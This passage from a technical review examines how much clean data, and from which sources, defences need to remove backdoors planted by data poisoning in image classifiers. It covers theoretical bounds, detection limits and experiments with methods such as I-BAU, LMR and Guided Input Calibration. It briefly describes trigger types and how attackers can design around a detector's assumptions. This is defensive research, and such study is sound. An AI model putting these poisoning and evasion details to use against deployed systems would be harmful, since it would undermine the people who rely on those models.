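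Let $\mathcal S$ be the distribution of the defender's images and $\mathcal T$ that of the images the model will meet in use, both with the trigger added. Under the bound, the error of a classifier $h$ on $\mathcal T$ is at most its error on $\mathcal S$ plus two terms. The first, $d/2$, is the largest difference, over all pairs of permitted classifiers, between how often the pair disagrees on $\mathcal S$ and how often it disagrees on $\mathcal T$. The second, $\beta$, is the lowest combined error on $\mathcal S$ and $\mathcal T$ that any single permitted classifier can achieve. As *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows, $\beta$ appears because the proof compares $h$ with that classifier, and that classifier with the true labels, instead of comparing $h$ with the true labels directly.

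Neither term contains $n$, so more data shrinks only the terms in I-BAU's own bound. If half of $d$ is 0.1, the guarantee can't go below 10% error, whether the defender has 500 images from the wrong source or five million.

A defender could estimate $d$ from unlabelled images of both kinds, although *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) warns that the search over classifiers makes this hard. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the last term as impossible to estimate. That term depends on the correct labels for images from $\mathcal T$, which a defender with only outside data doesn't have.

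These results concern what a defender can prove. A large $d$ removes the guarantee, but the repair may still work, and only experiments can show whether it does. *RePAIR* (2026), a defence for models that label every pixel of an image, bounds how many clean predictions the repair changes, but states that this is no guarantee for future clean data and that it does not claim its reference images are truly clean.

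### Fine-tuning under a strongly convex loss

Fine-tuning has a more encouraging theorem, from Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*. They study models whose owners keep updating them with new data. In their analysis the attacked model minimises a mixture of two losses, $\alpha L_p+(1-\alpha)L_0$, where $L_0$ is the loss on clean data, $L_p$ is the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label, and $\alpha$ is the share of poison. They assume that both losses are strongly convex. Each loss, as a function of the weights, then has the shape of a bowl that curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount ($\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_p$), so it has a single lowest point. If $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ is the poisoned model and $\theta^*$ the best model for clean data, then

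$$\|\theta_{\text{mix}}-\theta^*\|\ \le\ \frac{\alpha\,\|\nabla L_p(\theta^*)\|}{\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_0}$$

The poison can only push the model a limited distance from $\theta^*$. Fine-tuning on clean data then minimises $L_0$ alone, and the only minimum of $L_0$ is $\theta^*$. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a suitably shrinking step size gets within a distance $\epsilon$ of $\theta^*$ in a number of steps that is proportional to $1/\epsilon$ and rises with $\alpha$.

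The theorem requires fine-tuning data from the original distribution, and the paper leaves other data to future work. The theorem is also stated in terms of steps rather than images, as if every step could use fresh data. A defender with 500 images has to reuse them, so fine-tuning moves towards the minimum of the loss on those 500. With a bowl-shaped loss, the end point doesn't depend on the starting point, so a defender who fine-tunes for long enough gets the same model as one who trains from scratch on the 500 images. This removes the backdoor along with everything else the model learned from the original training set.

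Deep networks fall outside the theorem because their loss isn't bowl-shaped. Swapping two neurons along with their connections gives different weights that compute the same function, so the loss can't have a single lowest point. The bigger problem for the defender is that a backdoored network may already be at or near a low point of the clean loss, which leaves fine-tuning little to correct. Strong convexity rules this out unless adding the poison would leave the clean model unchanged.

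In experiments with ResNet-9 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues found that repeated fine-tuning did gradually weaken backdoors. They made the new data from half of the original training set, which is much more data than most defender sets contain. The results also departed from the theorem. As the share of poison grew from a low level, backdoors at first survived longer, but past a certain point they survived for less and less time, as in BackdoorBench. A learning rate schedule that rose to 0.5 and then fell removed most backdoors in a single update and kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at 91%, while a constant rate of 0.5 lowered accuracy to 60%.

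### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

Even the clean optimum $\theta^*$ might respond to something that looks like a trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use examples rather than a formal theorem to argue that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one example, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. An honest photographer could have supplied similar pictures with the same label. Another example involves no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make an ordinary model answer "tennis ball", and other researchers had found that antlers push CIFAR-10 models towards "deer".

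Suppose an attacker and an honest collector could each have produced the same dataset. A detector whose only input is the dataset must return the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them, however much computing power it has. The defender therefore has to assume something that rules out one of the two sources.

Khaddaj and colleagues show that existing defences rely on assumptions about the attack, often implicitly. Outlier filters rely on poisoned images standing apart in the network's internal activations. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to design an attack that violates it.

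A defender with no trusted data must therefore assume something about the attack instead. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which an extra training example changes the model's output the most. From this and a second assumption, about how well a linear formula predicts the effect of leaving out training images, they prove that the poisoned images are the unique solution of an optimisation problem. Solving it exactly is impractical, so their defence uses an approximate search, which the proof doesn't cover.

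Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption on eight attacks by training 100,000 models per attack on random subsets of the data. It failed at first for one attack with 5% poison. Each subset was half of the dataset and already contained so many poisoned images that adding more changed nothing, so the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Using subsets of 30% fixed this. They could see that something had gone wrong because they knew which images were poisoned, but a real defender would have to choose the subset size without knowing that.

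### Whether a trusted sample settles the question

A trusted sample shows the defender what clean data looks like. If cats in hats are as common in the sample as in the training set, the hats are probably natural. But a small sample gives little evidence about rare features. If a natural feature occurs in one image in 1,000, a set of 500 images will miss it with probability $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%, so its absence from the set is poor evidence that an attacker planted it. With 5,000 images, the probability of missing it falls below 1%. A post-training defender can't make this comparison because they have never seen the training set.

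Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a limit on backdoor detection that applies however large the trusted sample is. Their detector must decide whether someone poisoned the training data. It has the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, which is more informative than any number of clean samples. It must work for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that overlap by at most 0.1%. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, achieving an error rate of 10% would take at least $10^{3697}$ training examples. If the number of possible inputs is infinite, every detector does no better than guessing on some pair.

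This is less serious than it sounds, because the definition counts any sufficiently different distribution as a backdoor, even a harmless one. Suppose all possible clean images are equally likely and the "attacker" draws genuine, correctly labelled images from a random thousandth of them. That satisfies the definition, and nobody could detect it until images started to repeat, but it would do no harm. Pichler and colleagues do give a harmful example, a toy problem in which an attacker who knows the detector's statistical test shifts the classifier's decision boundary and still passes the test.

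In theory, detection can work in specific settings. If clean and poisoned inputs never overlap, a detector that knows the clean distribution can recognise any poisoned example. More generally, if the possible distributions are restricted enough for outlier detection to be learnable, a detector with a large enough clean sample can do almost as well as one that knows both distributions. A trusted sample can therefore be enough to detect poisoning, but only under an assumption that limits what the attacker might have done.

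*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) restricts the attacker instead. The attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. If computing power is unlimited, whether the defender can succeed depends essentially on the VC dimension of the class of models, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Large neural networks have a very high VC dimension, so the result gives little assurance that they can be defended this way.

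### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender can repair a model without knowing where a feature came from. Unlearning with trusted labels, such as training the model to call a dog in a hat a dog, weakens the shortcut whether or not an attacker planted it. The defender still has to guess what kind of pattern to add to the clean images, and the model loses some accuracy if the feature was useful, as antlers are for recognising deer.

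Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that defenders can remove backdoors even when cryptography makes them undetectable. The proof relies on an assumption about the true labels, not the model, for example that the correct label is close to a linear function of the input. To answer a suspicious query, the defender runs the model on two random points on a line through that input and extrapolates from the outputs. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the possible inputs, so an attacker who has corrupted only a few inputs will rarely affect it. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The procedure uses no clean samples, although checking beforehand that the model is accurate requires a few.

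Another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues does need trusted data. It covers functions, such as shallow decision trees, that a few large Fourier coefficients describe well. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify the important coefficients, then estimates their values from trusted samples, so the attacker cannot influence those estimates. The researchers also show that no method can give such a guarantee for every distribution. Nobody has shown that the labels of ordinary photographs fit the form that either construction requires.

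## Experiments that change the amount of clean data

Papers usually give the amount of clean data as a percentage of the training set, which can hide how few images there are of each class. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes and CIFAR-100 has 100. With 1% of the training set, a defender has 500 images on either dataset, which is 50 per class on CIFAR-10 and only five on CIFAR-100.

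| Budget | Images | Per class, CIFAR-10 | Per class, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 250 | 25 |
| 1% | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.2% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.02% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

A set of 500 CIFAR-100 images averages five per class, but an experimenter who draws them at random, without balancing the classes, has nearly an even chance of missing at least one class. The amount of clean data can also differ between defences in the same comparison. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* gives one defence 100 trusted CIFAR-10 images and another 5,000.

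### I-BAU with 2,500, 500 and 100 images

In 2021, Zeng and colleagues tested how well their method, I-BAU, and five others performed with less clean data. They used a single attack, which poisoned 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images with a watermark trigger. The table shows clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent. Without a defence, the model had a clean accuracy of 84.92% and an ASR of 99.96%. The column for 5,000 images comes from their main comparison, which includes the same attack.

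| Defence | 5,000 images | 2,500 images | 500 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 81.76 / 6.02 | 78.39 / 6.53 | 78.24 / 25.66 | 84.10 / 99.92 |
| DeepInspect | 82.88 / 7.24 | 80.63 / 10.07 | 80.17 / 1.14 | 69.51 / 1.12 |
| TABOR | 82.60 / 49.26 | 80.23 / 33.40 | 77.03 / 21.92 | 83.50 / 99.69 |
| Fine-Pruning | 81.64 / 99.88 | 81.36 / 99.58 | 78.10 / 85.68 | 73.00 / 97.80 |
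| NAD | 56.84 / 0.82 | 46.80 / 7.12 | 38.50 / 9.08 | 36.14 / 5.76 |
| I-BAU | 83.58 / 3.42 | 82.21 / 6.96 | 80.07 / 5.20 | 76.90 / 4.00 |

Neural Cleanse became much less effective as the amount of clean data fell. Its ASR rose from 6.53% with 2,500 images to 25.66% with 500 and 99.92% with 100. With 100 images, its accuracy was also close to the undefended model's, so the defence had hardly changed the model. A likely reason is that Neural Cleanse searches for a class that an unusually small patch can make the model predict. When the patch only has to work on a few images, small patches may exist for every class, so the attacker's target no longer stands out. TABOR, which also reconstructs triggers, failed in the same way at 100 images.

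I-BAU's ASR stayed below 7% throughout, while its accuracy fell from 82.21% with 2,500 images to 76.90% with 100. Zeng and colleagues conclude that every other method fails at 100 images, but this depends on their decision to allow a loss of up to 10 points of accuracy. With 100 images, I-BAU lost 8 points, while DeepInspect lost 15 but left a lower ASR. With 500 images, DeepInspect did slightly better than I-BAU on both measures.

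Even with 5,000 clean images, Fine-Pruning left the backdoor intact and NAD lowered accuracy by 28 points, so a shortage of clean data doesn't explain their poor results.

The set of scored images probably changed with the number of clean images the defender received. Zeng and colleagues give three of the results for 100 clean images to three decimal places (84.101, 83.495 and 99.687), and all three match whole numbers of images out of 9,900. They therefore seem to have scored at least Neural Cleanse and TABOR on every test image that the defender didn't receive. With that many test images, sampling error would be too small to explain I-BAU's loss of accuracy, although each table cell is still a single published result.

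Other researchers got worse results from I-BAU with a nominal 1% budget than Zeng and colleagues, whose own test with 500 images left an average ASR of 5.20%. In *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, Min, Pham and Sun (2024) ran it with 500 CIFAR-10 images against 12 attacks. On average, it left an ASR of 50.33% and reduced accuracy by 10.44 points. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, a 2026 conference paper by Yang, Xu and colleagues, reports an average ASR of 15.94% over nine attacks. Their 1% could be 500 images or 100, because they describe it once as a share of the training set and once as a share of the test set.

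The networks and attacks differ between these studies, and I-BAU seems sensitive to its settings. Wang, Hong and colleagues (*Trap and Replace*, 2022) found that I-BAU's published settings worked poorly on their network, so they searched for better learning rates before comparing it with their method. A claim that I-BAU works with 100 images therefore applies to one small network and one trigger, with settings that suited them.

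### When a shortage stops the removal

Some defences remove the backdoor equally well at every clean-set size tested, and Trap and Replace is the clearest example. Its defender has the whole poisoned training set as well as the clean images. The defender first trains a network on the poisoned set, with the extra task of reconstructing each input image. Reconstruction pushes the early layers to keep general visual detail, so the last few layers learn most of the link between trigger and target. The defender then replaces those last layers with new ones trained only on the clean images.

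Wang, Hong and colleagues varied the clean set against one attack with an almost invisible trigger:

| Clean images | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.74 | 84.01 |
| 1,250 | 0.41 | 83.31 |
| 500 | 0.56 | 76.99 |
| 250 | 0.77 | 72.00 |

The ASR shows no trend as the amount of clean data changes. This fits the design, because the new layers are never trained on triggered images and so have nothing to unlearn, however many clean images are used. Wang, Hong and colleagues say the method still succeeds with 2.5% of the training data, or 1,250 images, and for this attack the claim holds on both measures. With fewer images, the method still removes the backdoor, but the classifier is much less accurate.

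A shortage of clean data is more of a problem for defences that must first locate the backdoor. ULRL, a method by Min and colleagues, first trains the model to do badly on the clean images. It flags the final-layer neurons whose weights change most, resets them, and fine-tunes the model with a penalty that pushes those neurons away from their old weights. Min and colleagues tested ULRL on two networks with seven sizes of clean dataset, from 50 to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With 50 or 100 images, it didn't reduce the ASR enough for four of the more sophisticated attacks. They suspect that so few images make it harder to pick out the right neurons. Results improved clearly at 250 images, were best between 500 and 1,000, and began to fluctuate at 2,500 or more.

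Even at 1%, ULRL's success depended on the network. It left an average ASR of 1.23% on a ResNet-18 variant and 12.66% on VGG19, where one attack still worked 36.93% of the time.

Yang and colleagues report the most extreme result, that ten clean images were enough to bring the ASR to about 0.5% on CIFAR-10. Their method, LMR, also begins by training the model to do badly on clean images, but only to find the class the model then favours, which it takes to be the attacker's target. It then fine-tunes the model so that, on clean images of other classes, the suspected class scores well below the best alternative. Finally, it prunes the last-layer inputs that this step changed most and fine-tunes again. Yang and colleagues varied the clean set from 2,500 images down to ten and tested two attacks, one with a visible trigger and one with an invisible trigger.

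Ten images may be enough for LMR because picking one suspect class out of ten takes much less evidence than reconstructing a trigger. Once LMR has picked a class, its training objective does much to remove the backdoor. In a separate test where both methods had 0.6% clean data, ordinary fine-tuning left an ASR of 92.70%, and LMR's full objective left 0.69%. Yang and colleagues chose a learning rate low enough to make ordinary fine-tuning fail, and that choice explains part of the gap.

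Estimating an average also takes little data. The defence in *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) works on inputs as they arrive and uses clean samples to estimate the centre of the model's internal activations on normal inputs. For most attacks, its accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images levelled off at around ten clean samples. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the error with ten samples is about a third of the error with one.

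*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) also uses averages. It computes a typical activation for each class, then fine-tunes the model with a penalty on movement towards the target class. The paper varies the amount of clean data around a default of 5% for three attacks and reports a nearly uniform reduction in ASR with no harm to accuracy. It shows these results in a chart without giving the numbers. Its comparison with a rival method, MCL, is unclear because the main text says that MCL's accuracy drops by 20% or more, while the appendix says it drops when 20% or more of the clean data is available.

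Two studies of language models found different effects from adding clean data. *Lethe* (2025) trains a separate model on clean data and uses it to dilute the backdoor. Its ASR kept falling as the clean share rose from 5% to 80%, which is far beyond what is usually called "small". *BeDKD* (2025) trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned text, and adding clean samples generally raised clean accuracy but changed the ASR only slightly. The paper explains that a higher proportion of clean samples strengthens the normal task but weakens the pressure against the backdoor. For this design, a larger clean set can leave more of the backdoor in place unless the poisoned part grows with it.

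### What a shortage does to accuracy

Shrinking the clean set affects accuracy more consistently than it affects ASR. Accuracy fell for both I-BAU and Trap and Replace, and Yang and colleagues say that LMR's accuracy improves as the set grows. In *TARE*, changing only the amount of clean data changed the accuracy loss reported for fine-pruning by four points.

A defence loses more accuracy when it relearns more of the model from the clean images. Wang, Hong and colleagues tested this with the clean set fixed at 2,500 images. Against an attack that blends a picture into the whole image, replacing only the last layer kept accuracy at 88.04% but left an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.41%. Replacing three layers lowered accuracy to 83.82% and ASR to 10.59%, and replacing five lowered them to 74.99% and 3.01%. A defender with less clean data can replace fewer layers before losing too much accuracy,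 and so may have to leave more of the backdoor in place.

Min and colleagues tested Feature Shift Tuning, which resets the model's entire final layer. With 500 clean images, or 50 per class, it raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.76 points. On CIFAR-100, the same number of images is only five per class, and average accuracy fell by 18.70 points. It fell by 26.53 points on Tiny-ImageNet, where 1% of the training data is also five images per class. Losses are expected with so few images per class, although harder datasets and different settings could account for part of the difference.

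ULRL resets only the neurons it has flagged, and it did far better with the same images. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the ASR to zero for all eight attacks and raised accuracy by 2.26 points on average. The average rose only because of one attack, which had reduced the model's accuracy to 43.92% before ULRL raised it by 24.60 points. For the other seven attacks, accuracy fell by about 0.9 points on average, which is still a small loss for five images per class.

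The budget can also change how defences compare. *NT-ML* (2025) tests several defences with 1%, 5% and 10% clean data. The paper's own method has a large lead at 1%, but the others nearly catch up at 5% and 10%. If a paper tests only one budget, that choice could therefore determine whether a method looks much better than the others or about the same.

Test-set leakage may explain part of the rise in LMR's accuracy. Yang and colleagues say that they sampled the defender's images from the test set, and one of their plots covers all 10,000 test images. If they also measured accuracy on all 10,000, this overlap would inflate it. For a model that is normally 95% accurate, memorising 100 leaked images would add at most 0.05 percentage points, but memorising 2,500 could add 1.25, which would look like a benefit of having more data.

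### How much depends on which images the defender gets

None of these studies reports how much the results at each size vary between different draws of the clean set. Zeng and colleagues ran I-BAU 20 times to show that it is stable, but against a different attack and without varying the amount of data. Wang, Hong and colleagues ran Trap and Replace with three random seeds against four attacks, but only at the default 2,500 images, and they don't say whether a new seed also meant a new set of clean images. The standard deviations were at most 1.16 points for ASR and 0.33 for accuracy. Min and colleagues describe their results with 50 and 100 images as variable, apparently meaning that the results differed between attacks.

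The lack of repeats matters most for the smallest sets, where chance has the most influence. A random draw of 100 CIFAR-10 images, not balanced by class, has a roughly 45% chance of including five or fewer images from some class instead of the expected ten. A random draw of ten images misses between three and four classes on average, and includes all ten only about once in 2,800 draws. LMR's last step uses clean images to restore accuracy on the suspected class, but a random draw of ten has a 35% chance of containing no images from that class. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they took one image from each class.

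A good result on one draw of the clean set is weak evidence that a defence works, because a defence that fails on half of all possible draws will still pass a one-draw test half of the time. Researchers could measure this variation with little compute by keeping the backdoored model fixed, drawing the clean set 20 times and reporting the worst result along with the average. The worst result matters because a real defender has only one clean set and, without the trigger, can't tell whether it was an unlucky draw.

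The way clean images are chosen can also affect the results, even when their number is fixed. *TARE* corrected an error in its own experiments, where the choice of clean images had depended on the attacker's choice of images to poison. After the correction, the number of successful removals in its main CIFAR experiments fell from 47 to 37 out of 48.

### Why 100 sampled images differ from 100 collected ones

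All the image experiments that shrink the defender's set take fewer images from a standard dataset, so even the smallest sets match the evaluation images, keep the dataset's own labels and contain no triggers. A real defender's small set is likely to be lower in quality too, because someone who has only 100 images probably has trouble getting data at all and may have to accept a poorer match. I-BAU's success with 100 CIFAR-10 images therefore doesn't show that it would work with 100 images that a defender had collected.

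Each flaw in the clean data also affects a larger share of a small set, and these experiments exclude such flaws. With five images per class, one wrong label affects a fifth of the defender's data for that class, and one triggered image among 100 is a contamination rate of 1%.

The experimenters also have information that stays the same however small the defender's clean dataset is. A, Samavedam and colleagues ran each rival defence for 50 passes through the data and reported the result from the best pass, chosen by a score that combines accuracy with the reduction in ASR. A defender can't compute that score without the trigger. They could monitor clean accuracy instead, but at 80% accuracy, 100 images give a standard error of 4 percentage points, even if the defender uses none of them for the repair. That equals the total accuracy loss that Liu and colleagues allowed before they stopped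 pruning.

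## Experiments that change where the clean data comes from

A defender who can't get images from the model's own dataset could photograph new ones, download a similar collection or generate some with another model. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the source matters by giving the same defences the same number of clean images from each of five sources.

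### One budget, five sources

Wei and colleagues call images "seen" if the backdoored model trained on them and "unseen" if it did not. They divide unseen images into in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Their five sets are:

- Seen images, which come from the backdoored model's own training data. The experimenters knew which images carried poison and left them out, so a real defender would need a perfect filter to get the same set.
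- Reserved images, a random 5% of the original training set that they held back before the attack. This is the kind of data that Abad and colleagues recommend.
- Brightness-changed images, which imitate photographs taken in different light. The model's training deliberately included no such changes.
- Synthetic images, which they made with generative models.
- External images, for CIFAR-10 only. These are ImageNet photographs, shrunk to CIFAR-10's size and chosen by the recipe of an earlier dataset, CINIC-10, which matches ImageNet categories to CIFAR-10's ten classes.

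Each set is 5% the size of the original training set, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10.

Wei and colleagues also sort earlier papers by the data they used. They list BackdoorBench under seen data, which confirms what its accuracy figures had suggested, since Wei co-wrote BackdoorBench. They also list ANP under seen data, although Wu and Wang had kept the defender's images out of training.

The experiments ran on BackdoorBench with three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet) and two networks (PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19-BN). Each of the seven attacks poisoned 10% of the training images. One was BadNets. Of the others, Blended mixes a faint picture into the whole image, WaNet warps the image slightly, LF adds a smooth pattern, and Input-aware and SSBA create a different trigger for each image. SIG, the only clean-label attack, adds a wave pattern.

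Two of the seven defences leave most of the network unchanged. ANP prunes neurons, and NPD inserts a small filtering layer. The other five retrain the network: plain fine-tuning, NAD, Feature Shift Tuning (FST), FT-SAM and SAU. FT-SAM searches for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, and SAU trains on perturbed images, much as I-BAU does.

The table shows clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent, for six of the defences against BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18.

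| Defence | Reserved | Brightness-changed | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.03 / 1.28 | 86.91 / 0.28 | 88.44 / 0.46 | 82.74 / 0.00 |
| NPD | 87.85 / 0.20 | 87.58 / 0.38 | 87.30 / 1.00 | 84.33 / 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.72 / 1.90 | 88.23 / 1.57 | 86.19 / 3.23 | 76.42 / 1.67 |
| FT-SAM | 90.20 / 1.22 | 89.72 / 1.58 | 87.82 / 0.83 | 79.66 / 0.80 |
| FST | 86.53 / 0.23 | 86.31 / 0.53 | 85.04 / 0.29 | 77.55 / 0.29 |
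| SAU | 86.79 / 0.68 | 87.58 / 1.73 | 88.50 / 0.42 | 79.87 / 0.78 |

All 24 success rates are below 3.3%, so every source was good enough to remove this backdoor. The source mainly affected accuracy. Compared with reserved images, external images lowered it by between 3.5 points (NPD) and 12.3 points (fine-tuning). Synthetic images lowered it by about one point on average, and brightness changes by about half a point. SAU was 1.7 points more accurate with synthetic images than with reserved ones.

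The small loss from synthetic images may be specific to CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues note that good generators can produce images very close to the training distribution, and that they count these images as out-of-distribution for simplicity. If the generator learned from CIFAR-10, a defender without CIFAR-10 could not have trained it. Synthetic images also caused a far larger loss on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. After FT-SAM, the ASR was below 2% against three attacks, but accuracy was between 15% and 22%, which is too low for the repaired model to be useful.

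### When in-distribution data is essential and when it is less effective

Wei and colleagues call high-quality in-distribution data essential for effective purification in their abstract, but in their conclusion they describe it as good for preserving accuracy and less effective at neutralising backdoors. The two statements need not conflict, because "in-distribution" covers both seen and reserved images, and "effective" can refer to accuracy or to ASR.

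The abstract is broadly right about accuracy, which was highest with seen images for every defence and lowest with external images in every row of the table. But "essential" is too strong for backdoor removal, at least against BadNets. There, external images worked as well as reserved ones and left a slightly lower ASR with four of the six defences.

The conclusion's warning applies mainly to seen images. Wei and colleagues found that these could fail to remove a backdoor in cases where unseen images did better. Their main example is plain fine-tuning against the Blended attack. They had included the seen set to measure the best result a defender could hope for, but it gave the best result only for accuracy. Reserved images are also in-distribution, but the table doesn't support extending the warning to them, since they left an ASR of at most 1.9%.

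Wei and colleagues suggest that unseen data helps because its different content pushes the weights further from their backdoored starting point. This can't be the whole explanation, because reserved images are a random sample of the same dataset, so their content is no different. If reserved images also work better than seen images, the likelier reason is that the model hasn't memorised them. A shift in content would add to the model's errors, which would explain why external images change the model most, in both helpful and harmful ways.

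Changing the model more doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is removed, however. FT-SAM with external images lowered accuracy to about 80% against both Blended and BadNets, but left an ASR of 10.07% against Blended and 0.80% against BadNets. Wei and colleagues also found that unseen data could make the ASR more variable for attacks that defences already handled well with seen data.

The choice of source therefore depends on the defence as well as the data. Seen images are a poor choice for plain fine-tuning if the backdoor is hard to remove. External images do less harm with ANP and NPD, which change the network less. NPD lost 3.5 points, the least of the six defences, and ANP lost 6.3, the second least, though SAU lost only slightly more at 6.9.

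### Guided Input Calibration

Wei and colleagues propose a way to make poorly matched images more useful, called Guided Input Calibration (GIC). Before the repair, the defender adjusts each image so that the suspect model recognises it more easily. The adjustment $g$ solves

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_i \ell\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|g(x_i)-x_i\|\le\delta$$

where $f$ is the suspect model, $\ell$ is the classification loss and $y_i$ is the correct label of image $x_i$. The model's weights stay fixed at this stage, and only the images change. The idea is that the model learned to classify its own clean training images confidently, so its confidence can guide the defender towards images like them, without the defender having any for comparison.

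In the experiments, $g$ adds a separate pattern of small changes to each image. The procedure is:

1. Start with no change to the image.
2. Compute how each pixel affects the model's loss on the correct label, and shift the pixels to reduce that loss.
3. Keep every change within 0.1, which is about 25 of the 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat for 100 steps, then pass the adjusted images and their original labels to any defence.

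The next table averages the accuracy of the six defences against BadNets, in per cent.

| Images | Without GIC | With GIC | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 88.2 | 88.7 | 0.5 |
| Brightness-changed | 87.7 | 88.7 | 1.0 |
| Synthetic | 87.2 | 88.5 | 1.3 |
| External | 80.1 | 85.5 | 5.4 |

GIC raised accuracy in all 24 combinations of defence and source, and it helped most where the mismatch was greatest. It closed about two-thirds of the accuracy gap between external and reserved images. The ASR rose in 15 of the 24 cases, but never by more than one point. With FT-SAM and external images, GIC raised accuracy by 4.3 to 8.3 points across six attacks. On Tiny ImageNet with synthetic images, it more than doubled accuracy, but only to between 40% and 45%.

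It is less clear that GIC works by making the images resemble the training data. Wei and colleagues support this account with a theorem about a two-class model whose last layer is linear. Let $M$ be the greatest possible length of the feature vector that the model extracts from an image, and $W$ the weights of the last layer. Suppose the model gives an adjusted image and a training image the same probability $p$, and let $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the score behind that probability. The distance $d$ between the two feature vectors then satisfies

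$$d\ \le\ 2\sqrt{M^2-\frac{s^2}{\|W\|^2}}$$

The feature vectors of any two images are at most $2M$ apart. The theorem's bound is tighter than this only when the model is confident, and it tightens slowly as confidence rises. When the model's score is half the highest it could give, the bound is still about $1.7M$. The theorem also applies to any other image that gets the same probability, including one with a trigger.

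Confidence is also a weak guide because tiny changes to an image can produce it. In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2022), an adversary who could change each pixel by at most 8/255 (about 0.03) cut a road-sign classifier's accuracy from 93.8% to 9.0%. If changes that small can cause wrong answers, changes three times as large can presumably cause right ones without making the image much more like the model's training data.

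A simpler explanation also fits the results. GIC lowers the model's loss on the defender's images, so the repair has less error to correct and changes the weights less. That would protect accuracy but leave slightly more of the backdoor in place. Wei and colleagues describe much the same trade-off when they say that calibration loses some of the benefit of shifted data.

GIC could also backfire on images of the attacker's target class, where adding something like the trigger might be the easiest way to increase the model's confidence. The limit $\delta$ is meant to prevent this, and Wei and colleagues report that the adjusted images showed no sign of poison, even for attacks with faint triggers.

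They acknowledge that the method still needs images similar to the training data. The defender must have correctly labelled pictures of the model's own classes, and small pixel changes must be enough to remove the remaining differences from the training data. For a CIFAR-10 model, a correctly labelled photograph of a frog from another camera meets these conditions, but a photograph of a monkey does not, because CIFAR-10 has no monkey class.

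### Outside images and synthesised ones with I-BAU

Chen and colleagues, several of whom also developed I-BAU, had run a related comparison in 2022. They kept I-BAU as the removal method and changed only the images they gave it. The original images came from the backdoored model's training set, so they were "seen" in the later terminology. The out-of-distribution images came from a different dataset of the same kind: STL-10 for CIFAR-10, a set of Chinese road signs for GTSRB, and CelebA faces for PubFig, a face-recognition dataset.

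The remaining three sets consist of images synthesised from the suspect model, a process called model inversion. The simple version, which DeepInspect uses to make its substitute images, starts with random pixels and adjusts them until the model assigns the image to a chosen class. On colour photographs it produces something like noise. A better version, GMI, uses a generator that has already learned to produce realistic images from random codes, and searches for a code whose image the suspect model assigns to the class. FRED, the method Chen and colleagues propose, adds further conditions to GMI.

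The table gives average clean accuracy and ASR, in per cent, calculated from their published results.

| Images given to I-BAU | CIFAR-10, 9 attacks | GTSRB, 8 attacks | PubFig, 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85 / 7 | 97 / 5 | 86 / 17 |
| Out-of-distribution | 48 / 16 | 63 / 32 | 5 / 3 |
| Naive synthesis | 46 / 25 | 63 / 26 | 14 / 34 |
| GMI | 79 / 10 | 88 / 22 | 80 / 33 |
| FRED | 81 / 6 | 93 / 7 | 82 / 20 |

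Outside images did much more harm here than in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, and individual results varied widely around the averages. Against an input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, I-BAU with STL-10 images reduced the ASR to zero but left the model with 11% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Against a blended trigger, the repaired model kept 85% accuracy, more than with original images, but the backdoor still worked 71% of the time.

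The difference in appearance can't explain all of this. STL-10's pictures come from ImageNet, like the external set of Wei and colleagues, and nine of its ten classes are also in CIFAR-10. However, Chen and colleagues had the suspect model label the outside images, so its mistakes became part of the defender's data, and some classes received few images or none. The outside sets were also a different size, because I-BAU used every image in them, compared with 40 images per class for the other CIFAR-10 sets and 20 per class for GTSRB and PubFig. The comparison is realistic for a defender who has only unlabelled pictures, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a different source.

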